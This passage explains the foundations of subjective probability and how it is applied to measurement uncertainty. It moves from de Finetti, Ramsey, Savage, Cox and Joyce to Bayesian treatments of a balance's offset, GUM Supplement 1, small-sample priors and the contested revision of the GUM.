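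De Finetti also used bets that are called off if some condition fails. Such a ticket on *A* costs *q*, pays 1 if *A* and *B* are both true, pays nothing if only *B* is true, and refunds the price if *B* is false. Buying one ticket on "*A* and *B*" and a fraction *q* of a ticket on "not *B*" gives the same payouts, so the costs must match: *q* = P(*A* and *B*) + *q*(1 − P(*B*)). Rearranging gives P(*A* and *B*) = *q* × P(*B*), where *q* is the probability of *A* given *B*. This is the product rule, which a laboratory needs to revise its beliefs in light of data.

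The argument assumes that the technician will take either side of a deal at the same price, and will accept several deals together if each is fair alone. Ramsey knew that money complicates this, because a person may fear losing €80 more than four times as much as losing €20. He therefore measured how much people value outcomes before measuring their beliefs. To do this, he used a statement that they do not care about in itself and believe to degree one half. They show that degree of belief by not minding whether the payoffs of a bet on the statement are swapped. This is essentially the choice between two equal prizes that the JCGM describes.

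### Refusing a bet, and settling one

A technician might pay at most €40 for the ticket on "positive", sell it for no less than €60, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Ramsey answered that people bet all the time. Anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and staying at home is a choice too. A laboratory is in a similar position when it has to decide whether its balance is good enough for a job.

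This reply shows that people must choose, but not that a single number lies behind their choices. The technician who would buy that ticket at €40 or sell it at €60 cannot be made to lose for certain on it, because both deals are favourable if the fair price is, say, €50. The argument therefore rules out 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 as prices for both buying and selling, but it allows the buying and selling prices to differ. De Finetti required a single price because he wanted a way to measure belief, which is an extra premise. Some statisticians drop this requirement and work with lower and upper probabilities.

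Another objection is that nobody will ever observe the offset, so nobody can settle the bet. A better laboratory could check the balance, but a bet settled by its report would be a bet on another measurement. In practice this often makes little difference. A laboratory with a standard uncertainty of 0.01 mg is unlikely to get the sign wrong unless the offset is within about 0.03 mg of zero. If the offset has a rectangular distribution between −1 and +1 mg, the probability that it is that close to zero is only 3 percent. But this reply fails at the top of the calibration chain, where no better laboratory exists.

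A stronger reply is that the bets need never take place. The technician values the ticket on "positive" at €50 and the other two tickets together at €40, although the pair pays the same as the single ticket in every possible case. Putting two prices on the same payoff is inconsistent even if nobody trades. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, credits this reading to Ramsey and to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who called the Dutch book a "dramatic device" for displaying the inconsistency. In his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey also moved away from psychology and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

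### Savage's rankings

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage started from choices and assumed neither probabilities nor a measure of value. He considered a person who ranks acts, each of which yields some outcome for each way the world might be. The ranking must be complete, so that any two acts can be compared, and free of cycles. It must also satisfy the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome whenever some event *C* happens, changing that shared outcome should not change which act the person prefers. Savage proved that a person whose ranking meets these and a few more technical conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability distribution.

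In the balance example, suppose the technician would rather have a prize if *A* is true than the same prize if *B* is true. Now suppose both offers also give the prize if *C* is true, where *C* cannot occur together with *A* or *B*. By the sure-thing principle the preference stays the same, so the comparisons are additive. Ten tosses of a fair coin, which have 1,024 equally likely sequences, provide a fine scale for turning comparisons into numbers. If the technician prefers a prize on "the offset is above 0.5 mg" to the same prize on 204 of those sequences, but prefers the prize on 205 sequences to the prize on the offset, the degree of belief is 0.200 to within a thousandth.

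Many people's preferences do not fit Savage's account. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which people favour known odds over unknown ones. A technician with such preferences would rather have a prize on heads than on "the offset is positive", and would also rather have it on heads than on "the offset is zero or negative". On Savage's account, the technician's degree of belief in each statement would have to be below 0.5, but the two must sum to 1 because exactly one of the statements is true. The technician is treating aleatory and epistemic uncertainty differently, a distinction that the GUM's calculation does not make.

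Savage's defenders treat such preferences as mistakes that people should correct on reflection, like errors in arithmetic. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that the technician could toss a coin to decide which sign to bet on. The chance of winning is then one half whatever the offset is, the same as for a prize on heads. But someone who dislikes unknown odds can accept this argument and still dislike either bet without the toss, because only the toss makes the odds known.

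### Plausible reasoning without bets

The physicist Richard Cox (1946), in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*, derived the rules without mentioning choices or money. As Cox (1961) recalls in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, the article stated axioms and derived the rules of probability from them by Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The axioms make three assumptions:

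- A single real number gives the plausibility of a statement on given information.
- The plausibility of "*B* and *C*" depends only on that of *B* and that of *C* given *B*.
- The plausibility of "not *B*" depends only on that of *B*.

Call the unknown function in the second assumption *F*. Let *x* be the plausibility of *B*, *y* that of *C* given *B*, and *z* that of *D* given both. Someone can work out the plausibility of "*B* and *C* and *D*" by grouping the first two statements or the last two. Logic treats the groupings as the same, so the answers must agree:

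*F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*) = *F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*))

If *F* is smooth and increases with each of its inputs, it must be ordinary multiplication after a suitable rescaling of the numbers, which gives the product rule. A similar argument about "not" shows that the scale can be chosen so that the numbers for *B* and "not *B*" add to 1. Additivity follows because "*A* or *B*" is the denial of "not *A* and not *B*", which the other two rules cover.

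The physicist E. T. Jaynes built an approach to statistics on this result. His draft chapter *The Quantitative Rules* (1994) lists the requirements: degrees of plausibility are represented by real numbers, the reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense, and it is consistent. By consistency he meant, among other things, that two valid ways of reasoning from the same information must reach the same answer.

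Cox's theorem allows degrees of belief to be rescaled, so the technician's 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 do not by themselves conflict with it. They could be probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 on an unusual scale. A system of beliefs breaks Cox's requirements only if no rescaling can turn it into probabilities. Betting prices can't be rescaled this way, because they are amounts in euros.

Cox's theorem also has a technical gap. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (1999) constructed an example with a small, finite set of statements in which the degrees of belief meet requirements like Cox's but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Cox's proof requires enough statements for their degrees of belief to closely fill the scale. An offset that can take any value in a range, together with a supply of coin tosses, probably provides enough statements.

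The more serious objection is to the assumption that a single number is enough, which implies that any two statements can be compared in plausibility. The technician who quotes €40 and €60 denies this, and Cox's argument gives the technician no reason to accept it, because it begins by excluding two-number beliefs. Jaynes presented his requirements as a specification for a reasoning robot. A designer is free to build a robot that stores one number per statement, but that does not show that a person who declines to use one number is unreasonable.

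### Getting closer to the truth

Joyce accepts that the technician's prices are inconsistent but points out that the fault lies in preferences about tickets, while the laboratory wants to know what is wrong with the beliefs. He quotes the philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, who objected that a guaranteed loss of money has no bearing on whether the beliefs are true. He argues instead that beliefs that break the rules of probability are further from the truth than they need to be.

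The argument adapts a game that de Finetti and Savage devised. A player gets a dollar, names a number for each statement on a list, and later pays a penalty. The penalty is the average squared difference between each number and the truth, with a true statement counted as 1 and a false one as 0. Weather forecasters know this average as the Brier score. In Joyce's example, the player names 0.6 for a statement and 0.2 for its denial. The penalty is 10 cents if the statement is true and 50 cents if it is false. Naming 0.7 and 0.3 would have made the penalty 9 or 49 cents, saving the player a cent either way.

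The same thing happens with the technician's three numbers. Those for "above 0.5 mg", "above 0, up to 0.5 mg" and "positive", in that order, give the point (0.2, 0.2, 0.5). The truth must be (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 0). All three lie in the plane where the third number is the sum of the first two, but the technician's point does not. The nearest point in the plane is about (0.233, 0.233, 0.467). By Pythagoras's theorem, it is closer than the technician's point to every point in the plane, including all three possible truths. Whatever the offset is, the total squared distance to the truth falls by about 0.0033.

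De Finetti and Savage could choose any penalty they liked, since a player who wants money will try to reduce the penalty, but Joyce has to show that the penalty measures inaccuracy. He sets six conditions that any reasonable measure must meet, rather than insisting on squared distances. For example, inaccuracy must depend only on how strongly the person holds each belief and whether it is true, and moving one belief closer to the truth must always reduce inaccuracy. His main theorem is that, on every measure meeting these conditions, someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability could adopt other beliefs that obey them and are more accurate in every possible case.

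The requirement that moving closer to the truth must improve a person's score rules out scoring people by how well their numbers match frequencies, although that measure may look attractive. Suppose two of four statements are true. A person who gives all four a probability of one half scores perfectly, because half of them are true. Another person who gives the true ones 1 and the false ones 0.1 and 0 scores slightly worse, even though each number is closer to the truth.

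The theorem relies heavily on a condition that Joyce calls Weak Convexity, which requires that the set of beliefs halfway between two different, equally inaccurate sets be more accurate than either. Adding up plain distances instead of squared ones breaks this condition, and the argument then fails. The player who names 0.6 and 0.2 is off by a total of 0.6 if the statement is true and 1.4 if it is false, and naming 0.7 and 0.3 gives the same totals. The philosopher Patrick Maher raised this objection in 2002.

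Joyce defends the condition by saying that if a change in belief does not improve accuracy, repeating the change should not improve it either. This rules out a halfway point that is less accurate than both ends. But when inaccuracy is measured by plain distance, the halfway point can be exactly as accurate as the ends, and the defence doesn't rule that out.

A better reason to reject plain distances is that someone who believes a statement to degree 0.7 would expect a smaller penalty from claiming certainty (0.30) than from stating 0.7 (0.42). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, arguments of this type now usually assume a strictly proper measure. On such a measure, anyone whose beliefs obey the rules of probability expects a smaller penalty from those beliefs than from any alternative. This assumption rules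 out plain distances, but it requires accepting every probability distribution as a reasonable set of beliefs, which someone who doubts the rules may not grant.

A bet on the offset can be settled only if someone finds out what it is, but the technician's beliefs are closer to or further from the truth whether or not anyone does. The argument still assumes that the technician has a single numerical degree of belief in each statement. Joyce calls this assumption a "useful fiction" and relaxes it only at the end of his article.

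### Joining beliefs to frequencies

Even if the technician's beliefs about the offset obey the rules, the variance of the scatter is still based on frequencies, and the two variances must be in the same terms before they can be added. The philosopher David Lewis linked chance to belief in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Under his Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no other information about how it will turn out, should believe to that same degree that it will happen. About 16 percent of the balance's readings lie more than 0.6 mg above the long-run average, so the technician should believe to degree 0.16 that the next one will. A technician who sees a lorry shaking the building has extra information and may depart from that figure.

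Lewis's principle was about physical chances, and he thought that every chance would be 0 or 1 in a world where events are fully determined. The scatter in a balance's readings may come entirely from determined causes such as draughts and vibration, so metrologists need a weaker principle that matches belief to a known frequency when nothing distinguishes the case in hand from the others. A technician would probably struggle to defend any other number. Neither Lewis's principle nor the weaker one follows from the three rules of probability, since someone could obey all three while ignoring every known frequency.

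When the chance of an event is unknown, the principle and the product rule make the degree of belief in the event an average of its possible chances, weighted by the belief in each. Suppose an inspector at the balance factory thinks that the rate of faulty balances is either 1 percent, with probability 0.75, or 5 percent, with probability 0.25. The probability that the next balance is faulty is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.02. The probability that the next two are both faulty is 0.75 × 0.01² + 0.25 × 0.05², or 0.0007. That is more than 0.02², which is 0.0004, because a first faulty balance is evidence for the higher rate.

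The same reasoning leads to the GUM's sum of variances. For any given offset, the technician's degrees of belief about the scatter in the average match its frequencies, so the variance calculated from the readings is also the variance of those beliefs. If learning the offset would not change the technician's beliefs about the scatter, the two are independent, and their variances can be added.

De Finetti denied that objective chances exist, so he connected belief with frequency through judgements about order. Suppose the inspector thinks that the order in which faulty and sound balances leave the line carries no information. The inspector then considers "faulty, then sound" as probable as "sound, then faulty", and likewise for any two longer strings of the same length with the same number of faulty balances. De Finetti called such a sequence exchangeable. His representation theorem says that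 anyone who judges a sequence exchangeable, however long it continues, has the same beliefs about it as someone who assumes a fixed but unknown fault rate *θ*, treats the balances as independent given *θ*, and has a probability distribution over *θ*. The probability of any particular string of *n* balances with *k* faulty ones is the average of *θ*ᵏ(1 − *θ*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over that distribution.

Suppose the inspector with two possible rates finds that 2 of the first 20 balances are faulty. Any particular sequence of 2 faulty and 18 sound balances has a probability of 0.000083 if the rate is 1 percent and 0.00099 if it is 5 percent. Weighting these by the inspector's initial probabilities for the two rates, 0.75 and 0.25, raises the probability of the higher rate from 0.25 to 0.80. The probability that the next balance is faulty rises from 2 to 4.2 percent. A colleague who began with different weights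 would move in the same direction, and with enough balances the two would nearly agree, provided neither had ruled out the true rate.

The condition "however long it continues" is necessary. If a box holds two balances and exactly one is faulty, the order is still uninformative, but finding the faulty one first shows that the other is sound. No distribution over fault rates can give this result, because under any such distribution, finding a faulty balance either raises the probability that the next one is faulty or leaves it unchanged.

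Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, says that exchangeability "fills the gap between frequency and probability as degree of belief", but for the balance it fills only part of that gap. If the room is not warming up, the technician can judge the readings exchangeable. A version of the theorem for numerical data then lets the technician treat them as draws from an unknown distribution centred on the object's mass plus the offset. Taking many more readings can approximately settle bets about that centre, which partly answers the worry about unobservable values, but it cannot settle bets about the offset alone.

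The technician could connect the offset itself to frequencies only by judging this balance exchangeable with others whose offsets are on record. Otherwise, the distribution for the offset depends on the other information available.

### Consistent beliefs that disagree

All these arguments concern whether a person's beliefs are consistent with one another, and people can hold very different beliefs about the same offset while each being consistent. The probability that the offset is above 0.5 mg is 0.25 for someone who adopts the rectangular distribution and 0.125 for someone who adopts the triangular one. A third person might be certain, without evidence, that the offset is within 0.01 mg of +0.9 mg, and the offset would then add almost nothing to their combined uncertainty. No trader could make a Dutch book against any of the three, and none of them could find other beliefs that are sure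 to be more accurate.

The technician who started with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 has to change at least one of these numbers, but the rules do not determine which. The technician could raise the two smaller numbers to 0.25, or could lower the 0.5 to 0.4 and would then have to believe to degree 0.6 that the offset is zero or negative. Choosing between these changes requires information about the balance.

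## Measurement as Bayesian inference

A laboratory that has degrees of belief about its balance needs a way to revise them when readings come in. Bayes' theorem provides one, and it is a single step from the product rule. The probability of "*A* and *B*" equals P(*A* given *B*) × P(*B*), and it also equals P(*B* given *A*) × P(*A*), so

P(*A* given *B*) = P(*B* given *A*) × P(*A*) / P(*B*)

In a measurement, *A* is a statement about the unknown quantity and *B* is the data. P(*A*) is the prior probability, held before seeing the data, and P(*A* given *B*) is the posterior probability. P(*B* given *A*), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if *A* were true. The inspector at the balance factory used this theorem to raise the probability of the higher fault rate from 0.25 to 0.80 after finding two faulty balances in twenty.

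In 1993, the year the GUM appeared, the German metrologists Weise and Wöger published a theory of measurement uncertainty based on Bayes' theorem, which they wanted as the GUM's mathematical foundation. The Italian physicist Giulio D'Agostini thought they had added an unnecessary principle, and in *A Theory of Measurement Uncertainty Based on Conditional Probability* (1996) he derived the GUM's sum of variances without it. Lira and Wöger applied the Bayesian approach to a simple measurement model in 2001, and Kacker and Jones proposed it in *On Use of Bayesian Statistics to Make Guide to the Expression* (2003) as a remedy for the GUM's mixture of two kinds of probability. They all treat a measurement as an inference about a fixed unknown. On this view, the GUM's sum of variances follows from the inference and is not merely a convention.

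Physicists had used the sum for years without such a justification. In *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, D'Agostini (1995) lists the advice he found in textbooks, which was to add systematic uncertainties directly, to add their squares, or not to add them at all. Most physicists had settled on adding the squares, often because adding twenty or more contributions directly gave an absurdly large total. D'Agostini (1996) remarks that nobody seems to care that the formula "cannot be justified by conventional statistics".

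### From the readings to the mass

D'Agostini (1998), in *Bayesian Reasoning versus Conventional Statistics in High Energy Physics*, explains the inference using the example of a hunting dog. Suppose the dog has a 50 percent probability of being within 100 m of its hunter. Someone who sees the dog in a forest will conclude that the hunter has a 50 percent probability of being within 100 m of the dog. This conclusion is right if the person had no reason to expect the hunter in one part of the forest rather than another, and if the dog has no preferred direction. A person who knows that the hunter stays close to the road should give a different answer.

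Physicists also reason from a reading to the true value. According to D'Agostini, they say that probability is frequency and that science has no room for belief, but they readily give the probability that the mass of the top quark lies between 170 and 180 GeV. If probability is frequency, that statement makes no sense, because the mass is a constant.

For the balance, the average *r* of the ten readings equals *m* + *δ* plus the average scatter, whose standard deviation is 0.19 mg. Suppose first that the laboratory knows the offset *δ* and has a flat prior for the mass *m*, one that spreads belief evenly over a range much wider than the scatter. The posterior for *m* is then a normal distribution centred on *r* − *δ*, with a standard deviation of 0.19 mg.

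Since the laboratory does not in fact know *δ*, it has one such normal distribution for every possible offset. It averages them, weighting each by its belief *g*(*δ*) in that offset:

*f*(*m* given *r*) = ∫ *f*(*m* given *r* and *δ*) *g*(*δ*) d*δ*

Statisticians call this integrating out the offset. The variance of the result is the average squared distance from *m* to the overall centre *r*. That distance is the sum of two parts, the distance from *m* to *r* − *δ* and the distance from *r* − *δ* to *r*. The first part averages zero whatever *δ* is, so the cross term vanishes when the sum is squared and averaged. The square of the first part averages 0.036 mg², and that of the second averages 0.333 mg², the variance of *δ* under the rectangular prior. The total is 0.369 mg², and its square root is 0.61 mg, the same value the GUM gives.

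D'Agostini works this out for an offset with a normal prior, and the posterior for *m* is then also normal. With a rectangular prior, the variances add in the same way, but the posterior has a flat top and rounded edges.

The offset is one fixed number throughout this derivation, and *g*(*δ*) describes the laboratory's beliefs about it. The argument therefore applies directly to the "truly systematic effect" that troubled the GUM's critics. It will not persuade someone who refuses to assign a probability to a fixed number, because it assumes *g*(*δ*) from the start. But anyone who accepts *g*(*δ*) and the flat prior for the mass must also accept this way of combining the two figures.

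The posterior is a whole distribution, while a certificate usually gives only an estimate and a standard uncertainty. Krystek (2010), in *Bayesian theory of systematic measurement deviations*, justifies the usual choice of these two numbers with an argument from Gauss. If a laboratory reports the value *x*, the average squared distance between *x* and the possible masses is the variance of the posterior plus the square of the distance from *x* to its mean. This sum is smallest when *x* is the mean. The formula also gives the uncertainty that results from skipping a correction. If the staff know that the balance reads 5 mg high, with ±1 mg of remaining doubt, but report the uncorrected average, the standard uncertainty is √(0.369 + 25), or 5.04 mg.

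### What more readings cannot reveal

Bayes' theorem also applies to the offset. Its posterior is the prior *g*(*δ*) multiplied by the probability of the observed average given *δ*, and rescaled. An average 2.4 mg above 100 g implies a mass about 1.9 mg above 100 g if the offset is +0.5 mg, or about 2.9 mg above if it is −0.5 mg. Under a flat prior for the mass, these values are equally credible, so the observed average is equally probable for every offset. The posterior for the offset therefore equals its prior, even after ten thousand readings.

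The readings do make the laboratory's beliefs about the offset and the mass depend on each other. After ten readings their correlation is −0.95, and it approaches −1 with more readings. If the laboratory later learns that the offset is 0.3 mg higher than expected, it should lower its estimate of the mass by 0.3 mg.

To learn about the offset, the laboratory needs outside information about the mass. Suppose a certificate gives the object's mass as 2.0 mg above 100 g, with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 mg. If the laboratory uses this as the prior for *m*, the same ten readings give an offset of about +0.4 mg, with a standard uncertainty of √(0.1² + 0.19²), or 0.21 mg. This is a calibration, and for a Bayesian it is the same calculation as weighing an object on the balance, but with different priors.

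The GUM's sum is thus a special case that holds when the laboratory has no useful prior information about the object. When the laboratory has such information, its posterior will usually be narrower than the sum implies. Supplement 1, the GUM's 2008 companion on combining whole distributions, mentions this case in a note but leaves it out of the procedure.

The Bayesian calculation also covers several objects at once. D'Agostini derives the joint posterior for two quantities that share an unknown offset, and finds that their correlation is the variance of the offset divided by the product of the two combined standard uncertainties. For two objects weighed ten times each on the balance, the correlation is 0.333/0.369, or 0.90. If a better laboratory then finds the exact mass of the first object, comparing that mass with the balance's result gives the offset to within the scatter of 0.19 mg.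 The standard uncertainty of the second object's mass then falls from 0.61 to 0.27 mg without that object being weighed again.

### Distributions from information

JCGM's Supplement 1 describes every input to a measurement by a probability distribution that expresses degrees of belief, and warns readers not to interpret it as a frequency distribution. The division into Type A and Type B evaluations is no longer needed. A laboratory has to choose a distribution for each input and then combine them.

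When the laboratory has a series of readings, JCGM use Bayes' theorem. For other inputs they mostly use the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes introduced. The entropy of a distribution *g* is

*S* = −∫ *g*(*x*) ln *g*(*x*) d*x*

and it is larger the more evenly the distribution spreads its probability. The principle tells the laboratory to choose, among all distributions that agree with its information, the one with the largest entropy. Any other choice would amount to claiming knowledge that the laboratory does not have.

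The only information about the balance is that its offset lies between −1 and +1 mg. The rectangular distribution has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The triangular distribution has 0.50, and the belief that the offset is within 0.01 mg of +0.9 mg has −3.9. No distribution between the bounds has a higher entropy than the rectangular one. If *h* is the rectangular distribution's constant height, ½, and *g* is the density of any other distribution between the bounds, the entropy of *g* minus that of the rectangular distribution is the integral of *g* ln(*h*/*g*). Since ln *y* is at most *y* − 1, this integral is at most the integral of *h* − *g*, which is zero because both distributions have an area of 1.

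If the laboratory instead knows only an estimate and its standard uncertainty, the principle gives a normal distribution. If it knows only a best estimate *x* and that the quantity cannot be negative, the result is an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation is also *x*.

JCGM's treatment of imprecise bounds removes an oddity of the original GUM, in which a laboratory could call its own degree of belief 25 percent unreliable. If the maker rounded the balance's specification, "±1 mg" could mean anything from ±0.5 to ±1.5 mg. Under Supplement 1, the laboratory averages the rectangular distributions of all the possible widths. The variance becomes 0.333 + 0.5²/9, or 0.361 mg², and the standard uncertainty rises from 0.58 to 0.60 mg. The distribution now includes all the doubt about the bounds, and JCGM state that degrees of freedom for a Type B evaluation do not exist.

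To combine the distributions, JCGM use a Monte Carlo method, a calculation with random numbers. For the balance, a computer draws a value for *m* + *δ* from the distribution based on the readings, draws an offset from the rectangular distribution, and subtracts the offset from the value to get a possible mass. It does this a million times. The mean of the results is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the standard uncertainty. Removing the lowest and highest 25,000 results leaves an interval with a probability of 95 percent. The draws are a numerical way of doing the integral over the laboratory's beliefs. They do not imitate repeated weighings, in which the offset would stay the same.

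For the balance, the 95 percent interval is about ±1.08 mg, compared with the GUM's ±1.22 mg. The method does not require a factor of 2 or the assumption that the total is normally distributed, and it works for nonlinear models.

### Ten readings, and three

The standard deviation of the scatter has so far counted as known, but the laboratory has only estimated it from ten readings. Supplement 1 handles this with a prior for the long-run standard deviation *σ* that is meant to carry no information. It gives the same weight to the range from 0.1 to 1 mg as to the range from 1 to 10 mg, from 10 to 100 mg, and so on without end. Combining this prior with the readings and then integrating out *σ* produces a t-distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails. If *s* is the standard deviation of *n* readings, the standard uncertainty of their average is

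√((*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3)) × *s*/√*n*

The GUM uses *s*/√*n* without the extra factor. With ten readings the factor is 1.13, which raises the scatter term from 0.19 to 0.22 mg and the combined standard uncertainty from 0.61 to 0.62 mg. The difference is larger with fewer readings. The table shows the balance's combined standard uncertainty, in milligrams, if each set of readings has a standard deviation of 0.6 mg.

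| Number of readings | GUM | Supplement 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.67 | does not exist |

With three readings, the density of the t-distribution at a large distance *d* from the centre falls as 1/*d*³. The variance is the average of *d*², so at large *d* it adds up terms proportional to 1/*d*, and their sum grows without limit. An interval still exists, and for the scatter alone, 95 percent of the probability lies within 4.30 × 0.6/√3, or 1.49 mg, of the average.

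The GUM gives the same ±1.49 mg for the scatter alone, because it compensates for a small standard uncertainty with a large coverage factor. The two documents account for the same doubt at different steps of the calculation. The difference matters when a laboratory reports only its standard uncertainty, or combines it with others by the law of propagation, which can't be applied if one of the standard uncertainties doesn't exist.

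When the JCGM tried to bring the formula into the GUM, metrologists made it one of the most criticised points of the draft, according to Carobbi's *An informed type A evaluation of standard uncertainty*. The BIPM held a workshop on small samples at the end of 2019. The formula requires at least four readings, which is a serious problem in destructive testing, where each reading uses up a specimen. Cox and Harris had presented four readings as good measurement practice in *Revision of the Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2013), and advised laboratories with fewer to use historical or other information.

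That advice points to the prior as the real cause of the trouble. The prior makes a balance's scatter as likely to be between 10 and 100 g as between 0.1 and 1 mg, which a laboratory that owns the balance does not believe. JCGM lets the laboratory use what it knows about the offset, even from the maker's specification, but the standard formula treats the scatter as if the laboratory had never used the balance before.

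Carobbi's remedy is an informative prior. Suppose earlier work gave a standard deviation *σ*₀ with *ν*₀ degrees of freedom. The laboratory pools it with the new readings by averaging the two variances, each weighted by its degrees of freedom:

*σ*ₙ² = (*ν*₀*σ*₀² + (*n* − 1)*s*²) / (*ν*₀ + *n* − 1)

The total degrees of freedom, *νₙ* = *ν*₀ + *n* − 1, then replace *n* − 1 in the small-sample factor, which becomes √(*νₙ*/(*νₙ* − 2)). Suppose the laboratory has its ten earlier readings on record, with a standard deviation of 0.6 mg and nine degrees of freedom, and weighs a new object three times with the same scatter. The total is then eleven degrees of freedom, and the combined standard uncertainty is 0.69 mg. Even with a single reading, the combined standard uncertainty can be calculated, and it is 0.89 mg. The laboratory has to check that the earlier readings were taken under conditions like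 those of the new measurement.

If the laboratory has no records, Carobbi lets an expert supply the prior by giving a best guess for the standard deviation and a value that it will probably not exceed. In his example from electromagnetic testing, an expert guesses 1 dB and gives a 5 percent chance that the true standard deviation is above 2.5 dB. This corresponds to about four degrees of freedom, the same as five readings would provide. Carobbi is surprised that the debate overlooked pooling, since a clause of Supplement 1 already allows it.

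In 2017 Cox and Shirono suggested keeping the uninformative prior but cutting it off at a maximum value of *σ*. Carobbi objects that no data can then raise the estimate of *σ* above that limit. If the staff declare that the scatter cannot exceed 1 mg and the balance develops a fault, even a hundred readings with a standard deviation of 3 mg will leave the calculated scatter below 1 mg. The method also needs at least two readings. In 2023 the statistician Anthony O'Hagan and Cox proposed a set of simple informative priors for the same problem.

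These proposals solve the small-sample problem, but their formulas can't be applied without judgement. Someone has to decide which old readings are relevant, or how much weight to give an expert's guess.

### Whether information determines the distribution

Bayesians disagree about how much judgement a prior should involve. Weise and Wöger are "objective" Bayesians, who want the available information to determine the distribution. If two laboratories know only that their offsets are within ±1 mg, maximum entropy gives both the same rectangular distribution, and if their readings are also the same, both must report 0.61 mg. This is attractive in metrology because the figure on a certificate then does not depend on who evaluated the measurement.

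D'Agostini, a subjectivist in de Finetti's tradition, writes that he "completely" disagrees with Weise and Wöger about maximum entropy. For a continuous quantity, the principle's result depends on the chosen scale, since "what is uniform in *x* is not uniform in *x*²". He considers its success in statistical mechanics a lucky case, in which Planck's constant supplies the right scale. He compares the search for universally correct priors to the Byzantine debates about the sex of angels. Instead, he advises choosing a prior the way a careful person places a bet, and relying on an expert's guess when general principles are hard to apply.

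Subjective and objective Bayesians would often give the same advice. Suppose a technician has handled many balances of this model and seldom seen an offset near the limits. A subjectivist would let the technician use the triangular distribution, which lowers the combined standard uncertainty to 0.45 mg. An objective Bayesian would also reject the rectangular distribution, because the technician's experience is additional information. But maximum entropy can use that experience only as a constraint, such as a known variance, and "seldom near the limits" is not one. Someone has to turn it into a number, and two technicians with the same experience may choose different numbers.

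D'Agostini accepts this. He holds that a probability depends on the information of the person evaluating it, so it meets the ideal of objectivity only when everyone has the same information. Even then, he prefers to call it "intersubjective". In the 1996 paper, he adds that the choice of prior is not a fundamental issue.

He is largely right about the scatter, because people with different priors come to agree as readings accumulate. But in his own model, readings on the same balance do not change beliefs about the offset, so the laboratory's initial prior remains even after ten thousand weighings. The gap between 0.45 and 0.61 mg comes entirely from the choice of that prior, and only a calibration can close it. Objective Bayesians are therefore right to worry about priors in metrology, even if maximum entropy does not remove the need for judgement.

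Kacker and Jones made the more practical recommendation that laboratories either evaluate all Type A uncertainties by Bayesian methods or keep the classical figures and interpret them as approximations to Bayesian ones. With ten readings, the two figures are 0.61 and 0.62 mg, so the recommendation works well and changes almost nothing in the laboratory. But with three readings, there is no Bayesian standard deviation to approximate unless the laboratory uses an informative prior.

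### The attempt to rewrite the GUM

After 2008, the JCGM's guide and a supplement to it could give different answers to the same problem. The JCGM's working group on the GUM decided to revise the guide to match the supplements. The metrologist Walter Bich, who led the group, gave the reasons in a talk, *Revision of the GUM* (Bich, 2014). The GUM defines uncertainty in a Bayesian way, as doubt about the measurand, but calculates it in a frequentist way, from how results would vary on repetition. Cox and Harris similarly argued that the GUM had introduced degrees of belief only to get around a difficulty, and had then attached degrees of freedom to them "artificially".

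Early in the drafting, from February to June 2012, the group ran an online survey. It was opened by 200 people, and about 60 gave useful answers to a typical open question (Bich, 2012, *Report on the GUM Online Survey*). About a quarter of those who answered the question on Bayesian Type A evaluations showed that they understood the proposal, and almost all of these favoured it. Bich warned that the sample was too small to represent the GUM's users but found the outcome encouraging and saw no need for drastic changes. Most respondents agreed that the GUM should be consistent with its supplements, but only about a fifth thought the conflict between two views of probability within the GUM needed solving. Many of the others did not know of the conflict or thought it had no practical importance.

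The group circulated its draft in December 2014. The draft kept the law of propagation, made the small-sample factor part of every Type A evaluation, and dropped effective degrees of freedom and the Welch-Satterthwaite formula. Under the plan for intervals that Cox and Harris had described, a laboratory would use a factor of 2 when the distribution for the measurand is close to normal. Otherwise it would use 3 for a symmetric distribution and 4.5 for an asymmetric one, which are safe for a very wide class of shapes. If the resulting interval was too wide, it would use the Monte Carlo method instead. For the balance, whose distribution is symmetric but far from normal, a factor of 3 gives ±1.85 mg and the Monte Carlo method gives ±1.08 mg, so a laboratory would have had a strong reason to learn the more difficult method.

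The BIPM counted 1,073 comments on the draft, 905 on the main text and the rest on the examples, and opinion was mostly negative. Japan's national metrology institute, AIST, illustrated the draft's effect with a home blood-pressure monitor, accurate to ±3 mmHg, that gives five readings averaging 125.8 mmHg. Under the existing rules, the combined standard uncertainty is 2.59 mmHg and the expanded uncertainty is 5.6 mmHg. For the same readings, the draft raises the standard uncertainty by a quarter, to 3.23 mmHg, and the expanded uncertainty to 6.5 mmHg.

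Such changes would have been expensive, because many countries had adopted the GUM as a standard, and some as law. Japan pointed out that accreditation schemes and industrial standards were built around the GUM and would need rebuilding at enormous cost. It proposed keeping the GUM and publishing the draft as a separate document. Other critics found the draft difficult or could not see what they would gain from it. Cox and Harris had mentioned that larger uncertainties might help in comparisons between national laboratories, presumably because results with wider uncertainties disagree less often. But a laboratory that sells calibrations has little reason to welcome larger uncertainties for the same work.

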